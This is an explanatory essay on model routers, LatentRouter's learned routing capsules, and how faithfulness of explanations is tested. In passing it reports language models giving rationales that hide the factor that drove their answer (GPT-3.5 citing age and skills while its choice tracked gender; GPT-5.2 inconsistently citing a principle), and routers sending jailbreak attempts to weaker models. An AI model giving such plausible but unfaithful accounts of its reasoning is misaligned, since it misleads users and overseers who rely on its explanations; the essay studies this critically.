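# Can learned routing states explain a decision? Latent capsules, written rationales and faithfulness

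## Routers, latent states and rationales

A model router chooses which of several AI models will answer a query. Some routers base this choice partly on learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that no person has labelled. In *LatentRouter*, Cheng and Dong (2026) use vectors that they call routing capsules. The capsules improved the choice of model in their tests, but Cheng and Dong warn against reading them as "faithful natural-language rationales". A rationale states the reasons for a decision in ordinary language, and it is faithful if it correctly reports what produced that decision. The warning leaves open whether such vectors can explain a decision in some other way, and whether a written rationale would do better.

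### Why systems route queries

Companies that use AI can choose among many models that differ in price, speed and skill. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey of routing among large language models (LLMs) by Moslem and Kelleher (2026), describes how sending every question to one powerful model wastes money on the easy ones, while a single small model fails on the hard ones.

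One model can also be better than another at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a receipt and asks for the total, then uploads a rainfall chart and asks which month was wettest. The receipt requires reading small print, and the chart requires comparing the heights of bars. If model A is better with receipts and model B is better with charts, a sensible system sends the receipt to A and the chart to B.

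Cheng and Dong study this kind of query, a picture with a question about it, and their figures give an idea of how much routing could gain. MMR-Bench records how well each of 11 models answered a set of such queries. Always calling the strongest model scored 0.758, while an "oracle" that looked up the best model for each query after the fact scored 0.918. On VL-RouterBench, a similar collection with 17 models, the scores were 0.776 and 0.932. A real router can't look up the answers in advance, so the oracle's score is an upper limit that it shouldn't be expected to reach.

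Companies sell routers mostly as a way to save money. Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes a classifier that estimates how complex a request is and weighs the expected quality of the answer against its cost in tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the router's success rate in the company's own benchmark was ten points below that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Consumer products also use routers. 潘's *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese news report on how companies cut their AI bills, notes that ChatGPT has switched between models automatically since GPT-5. It also reports that the automatic router of OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, picks Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and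 OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.5 only about a tenth of the time.

Moslem and Kelleher separate routing from cascading. In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and the system passes the query to a stronger model only if the answer looks poor. A router in the strict sense chooses a model before any has answered, so its choice rests on a forecast. Explaining why it sent the receipt to model A therefore means explaining why it forecast that A would do well enough for the price. Many working systems combine routing and cascading.

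A router's decision is sometimes easy to explain. If a router sends every query of more than 500 words to the large model, that rule explains the decision, and anyone can check it by counting words. Routers that learn from data usually have no such rule.

### What happens to a query inside a learned router

A learned router is typically a neural network, which is a calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. Networks work only with numbers, so the picture and the question must first be converted into numbers. An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of input, and similar inputs get similar vectors. Two receipts from different shops will have embeddings that are close together, while the embedding of a beach photograph will be further away.

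From there the network computes more vectors, layer by layer, until it reaches an output. Any vector along the way is a latent state. It has a specific role in the calculation, but no one has assigned it a meaning. The twelfth number in a latent state might rise when a picture contains print. Or it might rise when the background is white, or for some mixture of the two that has no name.

Attention is a common way to combine many vectors into one. Suppose the receipt photograph is cut into patches, each with its own vector. The network scores each patch by multiplying the numbers in its vector by those in the matching positions of a learned reference vector and adding up the products. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and takes the weighted average of the patch vectors. For example, two patches with print and one showing only the tabletop might score 2, 2 and 0. The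 usual formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each score and divides each result by the total of the three. The weights are about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the tabletop contributes very little to the new vector.

End-to-end training sets the reference vector and all the other adjustable numbers. Developers start the network with more or less arbitrary weights, run an example through it, and measure how far the final output is from the recorded result. A standard procedure then adjusts every weight in the chain slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions the output is good, though nobody has specified what the vectors in the middle should contain. Cheng and Dong train their capsules this way, using records of how well each model answered, and they point out that a capsule retains information only to the extent that it helps predict which model will perform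 well.

Cloudflare's classifier, according to InfoQ, scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence. Someone who sees a high score for stakes knows at least what the designers meant the score to measure, even if it measures it badly. Someone who looks at the fourth capsule in LatentRouter has no such intended meaning to start from.

### Routing inside a single network

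The word "router" also names a component inside some individual models. A mixture of experts is a network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and an internal router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train the experts and the internal router together.

This makes the two kinds of routing rather different to explain. Model A is a product with a name and a price, and anyone can test whether it reads small print well by giving it some receipts. An expert is only part of a model. It cannot answer a question by itself, and its specialism, if it has one, need not match anything people would call a subject or a skill. The internal router also makes a new choice for each token, usually at many layers, so a single answer may involve thousands of choices. Moslem and Kelleher confine their survey to routers that sit outside a pool of independently trained models.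 Even these routers do not always choose one model for the whole query. They mention a system called R2R that sends individual tokens to a small or a large model, and uses the large one only where the two would reason differently.

### Three meanings of "capsule"

Three separate lines of research use the word "capsule" differently. In the capsule networks of *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017), a capsule is a group of neurons whose joint activity describes an object or part of one, such as a handwritten digit and the thickness of its strokes. In *R-Capsule* (Shan, Song and colleagues, 2025), a Reasoning Capsule is a language model's high-level plan for solving a problem, compressed into a few vectors. An auxiliary network learns to rebuild the written plan from those vectors. In LatentRouter, a routing capsule is one of seven learned vectors that summarise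 a picture and a question for choosing a model.

The shared name can cause confusion. Sabour and colleagues also use the term "routing", but their routing passes signals from one group of neurons to another and does not select a model. Of the three designs, only Shan and colleagues' includes training against a written text, so turning a Reasoning Capsule back into a readable plan is not evidence that the same can be done with a routing capsule.

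### Seven vectors and a sentence

Suppose the router has sent the receipt to model A, and the person who took the photograph asks why. The operator could show them the seven capsules, each a row of numbers beginning with something like 0.31, −1.20, 0.07, or give them a sentence such as "this image contains dense text, so model A was chosen." Does either explain why the router chose model A?

One advantage of the capsules is that they took part in the calculation. But the figures don't show whether the router responded to the print, the creases in the paper or the white background.

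The sentence is easy to understand, and its first half is easy to check by looking at the receipt. The word "so" is harder to check, because the router may have picked model A for another reason. It may have rated A and B equally good and picked A because it was cheaper. B may have been offline. Or A may have had a good record on past queries that were similar because of poor lighting. In each case the image does contain dense text, but the sentence gives the wrong reason for the choice. These reasons are plausible because Cheng and Dong build price, availability and each model's record on similar queries into their router.

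The origin of the sentence also matters. A programmer might have written a template that prints it whenever the router picks model A. A language model might have written it afterwards from the picture and the name of the chosen model, without access to the router's calculation. A careful analysis of the router could also have produced the same wording. People may find the explanation convincing in any of these cases. That would make it plausible, which is a separate property from being faithful.

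### Who wants an explanation, and for what

How much this matters depends on who wants the explanation. An engineer wants one to help fix a fault. If receipts keep going to a model that misreads them, the router may not be detecting small print, its record of the model's skill may be out of date because the provider has changed the model, or someone may have set the cost penalty too high. Each fault needs a different repair, so the engineer needs an explanation that distinguishes between them and predicts the effect of a change. Nobody else needs to be able to read it.

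Lai and Ye, whose work Moslem and Kelleher review, found that many routers pick the most expensive model far too often once the budget allows it, even where a cheaper one would do. They call this routing collapse. It affects routers that predict a score for every model and then take the highest. When several models are nearly tied, a small prediction error can change which one is chosen. A sentence about the picture, such as one mentioning dense text, might do little to explain such a choice, because the router chose that model when two scores were almost equal and one of them was slightly wrong.

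A user wants to dispute a choice, or at least influence it. In *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say*, Eisele (2026) writes as a developer whose coding assistant selects models automatically. Eisele likes the convenience but wants to "see and influence the decision", especially when an investigation gets stuck, and points out that repeated explanations and corrections can cancel out the savings from a cheaper model. A user in this position needs a short explanation, in ordinary words, about the query at hand. It would help most if it included what would have led to a different model, because the user can act on that.

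Users also have reason to distrust a provider's explanations of its routing. Mahmood, in work that Moslem and Kelleher discuss, models routing as a game between a provider and a customer who can rephrase a request or give up. When the models that are cheapest for the provider are not the ones that serve the customer best, the two benefit from different routing policies. In the worst case, the provider gains by making its models slower, because discouraged customers cost less to serve. A provider with that incentive could still give a pleasant reason for every choice, and the customer could not check it.

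An auditor, such as a regulator or an outside inspector, is more interested in patterns across many thousands of queries than in one receipt. Moslem and Kelleher warn that a router built to save money could give worse answers to speakers of underrepresented languages, even if no individual decision reflects an intent to do so. Cheng and Dong see a similar danger when the records used to judge the models contain too few examples of certain languages, document formats or accessibility-related inputs. Moslem and Kelleher also cite a benchmark by Kassem and colleagues in which some routers sent jailbreaking attempts (requests worded to get around a model's safety rules) to weaker and less safe models.

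An auditor examining a router needs explanations that can be compared across decisions and that would reveal a factor the operator never mentions. A thousand rationales of the form "simple question, so the small model" could all sound reasonable while the router was responding to the language the question was written in. The auditor would have to translate a question into English and check whether it went to the same model.

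## How LatentRouter's capsules choose a model

LatentRouter predicts how well each available model would answer a query, subtracts a penalty for expected cost, and sends the query to the model with the highest score. Cheng and Dong call this counterfactual prediction because only the chosen model answers. Their formulas show how a capsule can affect the choice, but also that information can reach the score without passing through the capsules.

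The quantity that the router forecasts is a model's utility. If yᵢ(x) is the quality of model i's answer to query x, and cᵢ(x) is the cost of that answer, then the utility is

uᵢ(x) = yᵢ(x) − λcᵢ(x)

The operator sets the cost weight λ (lambda). At zero, cost has no effect on the choice. The higher λ is, the more an expensive model has to outperform a cheap one to be chosen.

To send different queries to different models, a router needs a calculation in which the query and the model interact. LatentRouter does this with two sets of vectors. Cheng and Dong prove in an appendix that if a router only adds a difficulty rating for the query to a skill rating for the model, it ranks the same model first for every query. The receipt's rating is part of both model A's total and model B's, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Such a router could never send the receipt to A and the rainfall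 chart to B.

### Capsules and model tokens

The capsules represent the query. LatentRouter computes them by attention, as in the earlier tabletop example, but with seven reference vectors instead of one, each applied to the picture and the question together:

rₖ = CrossAttn(zₖ, [V; Q]), for k = 1 to 7

V is the set of image vectors, Q the set of question vectors, zₖ the reference vector and rₖ the resulting capsule. The reference vectors stay the same for every query, while the capsules change. One capsule might draw mostly on the image patches that contain print and the word "total", and another evenly on all the patches and words. Cheng and Dong use several capsules because they expect a single average to blur together features that matter to different models.

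The second set represents the models. Each model has a capability token, which in this context means a vector and not a fragment of text. A learned conversion φ produces it from four ingredients:

aᵢ = φ(performance profile, average cost, delay, record relevant to this query)

The profile summarises how well the model did on past queries, overall and by type of task. The fourth ingredient is more specific to the query. The router finds the past queries most similar to the receipt and calculates how often model A answered them correctly, and how far that differs from A's usual accuracy. It also has a linear predictor, which estimates A's accuracy from a weighted sum of the query's features. Cheng and Dong combine these into one calibrated estimate for each model, πᵢ(x), which the router calculates before it uses any capsules.

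### Two rounds of updates

The router then updates both sets of vectors in two rounds. Cheng and Dong call this stage latent communication, but it uses only more attention, with no words or messages. Each round has three steps.

It begins with the model tokens. For each model, the router calculates how much weight to give each capsule:

αᵢₖ = softmaxₖ(Waᵢ · Urₖ / √d)

W and U are learned tables of weights, d is the length of the vectors, and softmax converts scores into weights, as in the tabletop example. The router averages the capsules using the softmax weights, and a small network merges the average into the model's token. The softmax weights can differ between models, so A's token may draw heavily on the third capsule while B's hardly uses it. These weights don't explain the decision by themselves, because we can't tell from a large weight on the third capsule what that capsule contains.

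Next, the router mixes the model tokens. A learned function compares each pair of tokens and influences how much of one goes into the other. The router leaves out offline models. A's token therefore depends on which other models are available, so the forecast for A can change when the operator withdraws B, even if the picture, the question and A itself stay the same.

Finally, the router updates the capsules from the model tokens. It gives each model a provisional score and gives more weight to the models near the top:

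ωᵢ = softmaxᵢ(−(highest score − sᵢ) / τ)

The temperature τ (tau) controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. With invented scores of 0.75 and 0.70 and a temperature of 0.1, the weights would be 0.62 and 0.38. Each capsule then takes in information from the weighted model tokens.

This last step makes capsules harder to interpret. Only the initial capsules depend on the query alone. After the first round, they also contain information about the models, including how those models did on similar queries. If a researcher found information that favoured A in a final capsule for the receipt, some of it might come from A's record rather than the picture.

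### From vectors to a score

After two rounds, an outcome head (a small network shared by all the models) turns each model's token into a forecast of answer quality:

μᵢ = ψ⁻¹(ψ(πᵢ(x)) + g(aᵢ))

The calculation starts from πᵢ(x), the estimate from past queries, and adds an adjustment g(aᵢ) based on the final token. The function ψ (psi) converts the estimate to a scale on which the adjustment can be added, and ψ⁻¹ converts the sum back. For answers that are either right or wrong, a common choice of ψ is the logarithm of the odds. For example, an estimate of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Adding 0.29 on the logarithmic scale raises the odds to about 4 to 1, which gives a forecast of 0.80. If the adjustment is zero, the forecast equals the estimate from past queries.

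The head also predicts how uncertain each forecast is, which is why Cheng and Dong call it distributional. This uncertainty affects training but is not part of the final score formula, so two models with the same forecast score equally even if one forecast is much less certain.

The router then applies a small correction:

Δᵢ = ρ · tanh(h(aᵢ, pooled capsules))

Here h is another learned function, and its inputs include the seven final capsules combined into one vector. The function tanh always gives a number between −1 and 1, so the correction cannot exceed ρ (rho) in either direction. The final score is the corrected quality minus the weighted cost:

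sᵢ = μᵢ + Δᵢ − λĉᵢ

The cost ĉᵢ is also a forecast, because the price depends on the length of an answer the model has not written yet.

The capsules can affect this score through the model tokens and the correction. The quality forecast starts from the estimate πᵢ(x), which does not depend on any of the seven capsules.

### A worked example

Suppose the router is choosing between models A and B for the receipt, with ρ set to 0.03. All the numbers below are invented.

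| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from past queries, π | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Forecast after the head's adjustment, μ | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Correction, Δ | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Corrected quality | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Forecast cost | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Score when λ = 0 | **0.79** | 0.71 |
| Score when λ = 0.1 | **0.74** | 0.70 |
| Score when λ = 0.3 | 0.64 | **0.68** |

A's predicted quality is 0.08 higher than B's, but A costs 0.40 more, so the choice changes from A to B when λ passes 0.20. At λ = 0.3, the router sends the receipt to B despite A's higher predicted quality, so "This image contains dense text" would be a poor explanation of that choice.

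The estimates from past queries would have led to the same choice at all three values of λ. At 0.1, for example, they give A 0.70 and B 0.69, so the receipt would have gone to A even if the capsules had been blank. At a fourth value, λ = 0.15, these estimates alone would favour B, by 0.685 to 0.675, but the full calculation favours A, by 0.715 to 0.695. A correct explanation of the choice would have to mention the later adjustments only at this fourth value.

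The correction cannot change the quality ranking here. At most, it could lower A from 0.80 to 0.77 and raise B from 0.70 to 0.73. Cheng and Dong prove more generally that the correction cannot reverse the order of two forecasts that differ by more than 2ρ, which is 0.06 in the example. If B's forecast were 0.76, the gap would be 0.04, and the largest corrections would put B ahead by 0.79 to 0.77.

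Cost can bring the models' scores close enough for the correction to matter again. At λ = 0.2, the scores before correction are 0.70 for A and 0.68 for B. Corrections of −0.02 and +0.02 would then send the receipt to B, although the gap in forecast quality is still 0.10. The limit applies only to this last step. The capsules also help determine g(aᵢ), and the formula doesn't limit that adjustment in the same way, so the capsules can be important even when ρ is small.

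### What the training rewards

Training on the recorded results reduces a total loss, a number that is higher when the forecasts are worse:

L = L_dist + αL_pair + βL_list + γL_util + ηL_res

The Greek letters weight the parts. The main part, L_dist, penalises forecasts that gave the actual outcome a low probability. When answers are scored as right or wrong, a forecast of 0.80 gives a loss of 0.22 if the model answers correctly and 1.61 if it does not.

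The second part concerns the order of the models. For every pair in which model i did better than model j, it adds

log(1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If A was better and the router scored it 0.08 higher than B, the penalty is about 0.65. If the router had instead scored B 0.08 higher, the penalty would be 0.73. L_list compares the forecasts for the whole pool with the recorded results, L_util penalises the squared error of each score, and L_res penalises large corrections.

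Cheng and Dong set λ to zero during training, so cost doesn't affect these scores. They add the cost penalty only when the router is in use, so an operator can change λ without retraining. Training therefore rewards capsules for helping to predict quality, regardless of price.

None of the five parts penalises two capsules for holding the same information or fixes which capsule holds what, so a second training run could distribute the information differently. Cheng and Dong remark that a capsule keeps only what helps the forecast. This fairly describes what the training rewards, but the losses do not guarantee it, because they contain no term that removes useless information. If a capsule retains the colour of the tabletop and this does no harm, little in the training would remove it.

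The information that does help may also be incidental, such as the poor lighting mentioned earlier or a style of photograph that happened to be common among the queries one model failed.

### How well it works

Cheng and Dong tested LatentRouter on two collections of queries. *MMR-Bench* (Ma, Lai and Ye, 2026) contains 11,000 queries about documents, everyday pictures and mathematics. *VL-RouterBench* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 30,540 queries from 14 datasets. The table shows the average quality of the chosen models' answers when cost is ignored.

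| | MMR-Bench | VL-RouterBench |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.918 | 0.932 |
| LatentRouter | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| Best competing router | 0.759 | 0.790 |
| Always the strongest model | 0.758 | 0.776 |
| LatentRouter without capsules | 0.770 | 0.797 |
| Without model tokens | 0.766 | 0.789 |
| Without latent communication | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| Without distributional prediction | 0.764 | 0.792 |
| Without the bounded correction | 0.776 | 0.784 |
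| Plain Transformer, 2 layers | 0.763 | 0.801 |
| Plain Transformer, 4 layers | 0.765 | 0.802 |

LatentRouter beat every competitor, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap between the strongest model and the oracle on MMR-Bench, and a quarter on VL-RouterBench.

The size of LatentRouter's lead depends partly on how well Cheng and Dong adapted the other routers. Huang and colleagues had ranked RouterDC first on their own benchmark, but in Cheng and Dong's comparison it scored only 0.732 on that benchmark, worse than always calling the strongest model. Ma and colleagues got their best average results from LinearMFRouter, which Cheng and Dong did not include.

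LatentRouter also came first when cost was included in the score, with 0.786 on MMR-Bench and 0.812 on VL-RouterBench. The MMR-Bench figure is answer quality averaged over the full range of budgets. The VL-RouterBench figure is harder to interpret. Cheng and Dong say they use the benchmark's Rank Score, which Huang and colleagues define as a weighted harmonic mean of accuracy and cheapness. By that formula, a model's score equals its accuracy only if its accuracy and cheapness are equal. Yet the strongest model and the cheapest model each have the same score with and without cost.

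### What the ablations show

In an ablation, researchers remove one component, retrain the system and measure how much performance drops. Ablations are better evidence about the design than the comparison with other routers, because everything else stays the same. Without capsules, LatentRouter's score fell by 0.022 on MMR-Bench and 0.018 on VL-RouterBench. Scores varied by no more than about 0.003 between training runs, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

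Latent communication contributes more than the capsules do. Removing it lowered the router's score by 0.034 on both benchmarks, which left it no better on MMR-Bench than always calling the strongest model. Without capsules, the router still outperformed every competitor.

Cheng and Dong also varied the number of capsules. Averaged over both benchmarks, with and without cost, the router scored 0.781 with one capsule, 0.790 with four, 0.801 with seven and 0.795 with twelve. They take the rise up to seven as a sign that several capsules preserve different signals. They may be right, but the rise could also come from added capacity, since seven vectors can hold more information than one.

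A single capsule did about as well as no capsules, which averaged 0.784 over the two scores in the table. Cheng and Dong do not say what replaced the capsules in the version without them. If it was one vector summarising the whole query, the ablation compared seven summaries with one, and the benefit comes from having several summaries.

A Transformer is a standard network built from layers of attention. Plain Transformers did worse than LatentRouter, and doubling their depth from two layers to four barely changed the result, so the way LatentRouter arranges its calculations seems to matter.

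LatentRouter's forecasts are rough. Cheng and Dong measured how closely the predicted ranking of the models matched the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. LatentRouter scored 0.425, compared with 0.411 without latent communication, and both scores varied by more than 0.07. Even a faithful explanation of a routing decision will therefore often explain a mistaken forecast.

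### Capsules or past record

These experiments do not show how much the capsules and the bypass each contribute to LatentRouter's results. The simplest way to use the past record is a nearest-neighbour router, which finds similar past queries and picks the model that did best on them. In Cheng and Dong's tests, this router scored 0.726 and 0.770, below the strongest single model on both benchmarks. On this evidence, the record on similar queries alone cannot account for LatentRouter's results.

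Nearest-neighbour routing did much better in other studies. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 ways of routing text queries on five benchmarks. Nearest-neighbour routing was among the top two on all five, though the top five methods differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) reports that nearest-neighbour routing also matched or beat more complex routers on multimodal benchmarks, and that it lost less accuracy when the kind of query changed (2.63 points against 6.67).

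Lu and colleagues think most routers learn which models are good in general and very little about which model suits a particular query. They did not test LatentRouter, which does more than pick the model that is best overall, since it outperforms the strongest single model. But their results are a reason to doubt that a good score means a router's latent states contain subtle information about the query.

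LatentRouter's gains were largest for reading text, charts and mathematics. A capsule that detects print could explain this pattern, but so could the bypass. The past queries most similar to a receipt are probably other documents, and a model that reads small print well will have a good record on them.

An experimenter could separate the effects of πᵢ(x) and the capsules by either replacing πᵢ(x) with each model's overall average or blanking the capsules, while leaving the other unchanged. Cheng and Dong report neither experiment. Their version without model tokens doesn't separate the effects either, because it removes the cost, the delay and the general profile along with the record. They did rule out one shortcut, the use of coarse labels that the benchmarks supply with each query. When they retrained the router without those labels, the scores stayed about the same (0.794 and 0.817).

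They also report no experiment on any single capsule. They did not test whether a simple classifier could recover the amount of print from the fourth capsule. Nor did they remove that capsule while keeping the other six, or replace it with the fourth capsule from another query to see whether the choice changed. Their description of the attention step mentions "visual text, layout, chart structure, or spatial cues" as signals that different models might draw on. These are examples of what the capsules could hold, but no experiment checks whether the capsules hold them. The limitations section in Appendix E is more cautious, calling the capsules "learned latent states rather than human-readable explanations" and leaving stronger interpretability tools to future work.

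## What makes an explanation faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that tests of whether an explanation is faithful, or true to how the model reached its output, should be kept separate from tests of whether it is plausible, or convincing to people. They give the example of a system with an extra component that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. It will tend to produce what a person would have said, whether or not this matches the model's calculation. This could do serious harm in court, where a judge might give weight to convincing reasons for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, even though the prediction was based on other factors.

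Finding an explanation sensible does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when it highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would still misstate which words mattered to the model.

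Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. An explanation of a router might be reliable for scanned documents but poor for holiday photographs.

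### Accuracy, completeness and readability

A faithful explanation can describe a bad decision. If a router sends a receipt to a model that misreads it, an engineer needs a correct account of why the router chose that model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) likewise treats faithfulness as only a matter of whether the explanation describes the model correctly, not whether the model is right about the world. Good decisions also don't guarantee faithfulness. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked models that reason in vectors instead of words and found that accuracy could rise during training while the answers became less responsive to changes in the reasoning steps.

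Some definitions of faithfulness include correctness. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues require a model's written reasoning to be sound, causally relevant to its answer, and complete. By that standard, a model that openly reports a bad argument is not faithful. This makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on the reasoning. But for the engineer, it conflates a router that decides for a bad reason with one that gives a false explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower definition separates these two faults.

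A complete explanation mentions everything that had a relevant influence. "The image contains dense text" may be a true reason but leave out the influence of price. Such an omission can mislead because people take a list of reasons to imply that nothing else mattered much. Barez and colleagues ask that an explanation include all the relevant causes, but not that it match the model's internal steps one to one. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the concepts an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were, and counts any influential concept left unmentioned against the explanation.

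Explanations of latent states need a more specific definition of faithfulness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) call an explanation of a state faithful if the state contributes to the output in the way the explanation describes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's steps also match the model's.

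### A toy router

Suppose a small router estimates the probability that model A is a better choice than model B, and picks A if the estimate is above 0.5. One of its inputs is a flag for large image files. File size doesn't affect which model reads better, but most of the large files in the router's training records happened to be scanned documents, which A handled well.

Suppose someone uploads a high-resolution photo of a receipt. The router chooses model A, and the operator's software prints: "This image contains dense text, so the router chose model A." An experimenter then reruns the query with parts of it removed. The numbers in this example are invented.

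| What the router receives | Estimate for model A | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query | 0.80 | A |
| Text removed | 0.78 | A |
| File-size flag removed | 0.35 | B |

The rationale is plausible, since the receipt contains dense text and A is good at reading it. But the rationale is unfaithful, because removing the text lowers the estimate by only 0.02, while removing the flag lowers it by 0.45 and changes the choice.

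A faithful explanation would be: "The router chose model A mainly because the image file is large. Without the file-size flag, it would have chosen model B. The text made almost no difference." Users would probably find this less convincing, and file size is indeed a poor reason for choosing a model, but the engineer would learn from it what to repair. The engineer might want to add that the router learned this pattern from scanned documents, but these two experiments do not test that claim.

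### Removing the cited reasons, or keeping only them

The experimenter's method is a simple version of a common test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that select parts of a text as their reasons, measure two quantities. If s(x) is the model's confidence in its decision on input x, and R is the part of the input that the explanation cites, then

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

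sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because confidence should fall when the real reasons are removed, and low sufficiency, because those reasons should support the decision by themselves. If only the text and the flag affect the toy router's estimate, keeping the text alone gives 0.35 and keeping the flag alone gives 0.78.

| Cited reason | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
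|---|---|---|
| Dense text | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| File-size flag | 0.45 | 0.02 |

The flag does better on both measures. Results from real models need a comparison with chance, because removing almost anything can change a model's output. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that judged whether film reviews were positive. Removing the words that LIME, an explanation method, ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random words. Keeping only LIME's words lowered it by 0.093, compared with 0.330 for random words.

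The two measures can rank the same two explanations differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this to an ambiguity in the explanations. The explanation "dense text", for example, could mean that the choice depended on the text or that the text was enough to produce it, and either can be true without the other.

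### Changing the input or the internal state

A counterfactual edit replaces part of the input instead of deleting it. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

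To measure this, they calculate the effect of each concept C on the model's answers:

effect(C) = average over alternative values c′ of D(answers when C is c′ ‖ original answers)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The method then correlates these effects with how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. In the toy router, removing the text has an effect of about 0.001 and removing the flag about 0.48. If the rationales cite the text more often than the flag, the correlation is −1, the worst possible.

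The method assumes that an edit changes only one concept, which can be hard to arrange. Shrinking the receipt photo, for example, would turn off the flag but might also blur the print.

An intervention directly changes a latent state inside the model. Šekrst and Geld take their standard example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature that seemed to represent Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had meant something else, the answer should not have changed in this way. Some doubt remains because the features came from a substitute network that imitates the original model, although the researchers measured the effect in the original.

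Researchers can't always intervene on a model's intermediate states. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proposes that changing an intermediate state should change the answer, but then relies on observation. The model it describes runs the same layers several times, and its answers after the second and fourth passes agreed on only 36.1% of a set of ambiguous questions. This is evidence that the later passes affect the answer, but it doesn't show what any particular state contributes.

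### Predicting the next decision

Simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. In the toy router, a person who believed the "dense text" rationale would expect a small, sharp scan of a receipt to go to A and a high-resolution beach photo to go to B. Both predictions would be wrong if the flag has the same influence on those inputs.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this by asking other language models to predict a model's answers with and without its explanation:

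normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises prediction accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, it closes 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across 18 models, this percentage ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation might raise this score without containing any information about the model's calculation. Mayne and colleagues tested this by substituting explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The difference suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information specific to its criteria, but explanations from unrelated models produced most of the gain.

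The score is also an average, and between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of "not taking active measures", but it swerved when the genders were swapped.

The result depends largely on which new inputs the test includes. If nearly all large files in a test set contain dense text, the false rationale for the toy router will predict the router's choices very well. Only small documents and large beach photos would show that the rationale is false.

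### When several reasons would do

A different router might give A a score of 0.80 if an image contains dense text or a table, and 0.30 if it contains neither. Suppose the receipt has both. Removing the text leaves the score at 0.80, so the text's comprehensiveness is zero. Keeping only the text also gives 0.80, so its sufficiency is perfect. It is therefore faithful to say that the text was enough for the router to choose A, but false to say that the router would have chosen B without it.

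Philosophers call an outcome *overdetermined* when it has several sufficient causes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that catches fire from burning grease and a lightning strike at the same moment. Either one alone would have burned the house down, yet both played a part. Similarly, an internal state may have contributed to an output even if changing the state leaves the output the same.

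When parts of a neural network are removed, other parts that were less active before can compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined how GPT-2-small, an early language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence. Removing the components that contributed most to this choice lowered the model's margin for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because backup components roughly tripled their contribution. An experimenter who looked only at the margin would have concluded that the main components hardly mattered.

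Joseph Halpern developed one remedy, which is to hold part of the situation fixed. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) applies it to a lender that refuses Alice a loan because she is a woman, without checking her credit, which happens to be poor. If Alice were a man, the lender would check his credit and refuse him too, so by a simple test, her gender made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that no credit check failed, changing her gender does change the decision. For the router, the experimenter can remove the table first and then see whether the text matters. To do this, the experimenter needs some idea of which other causes to look for.

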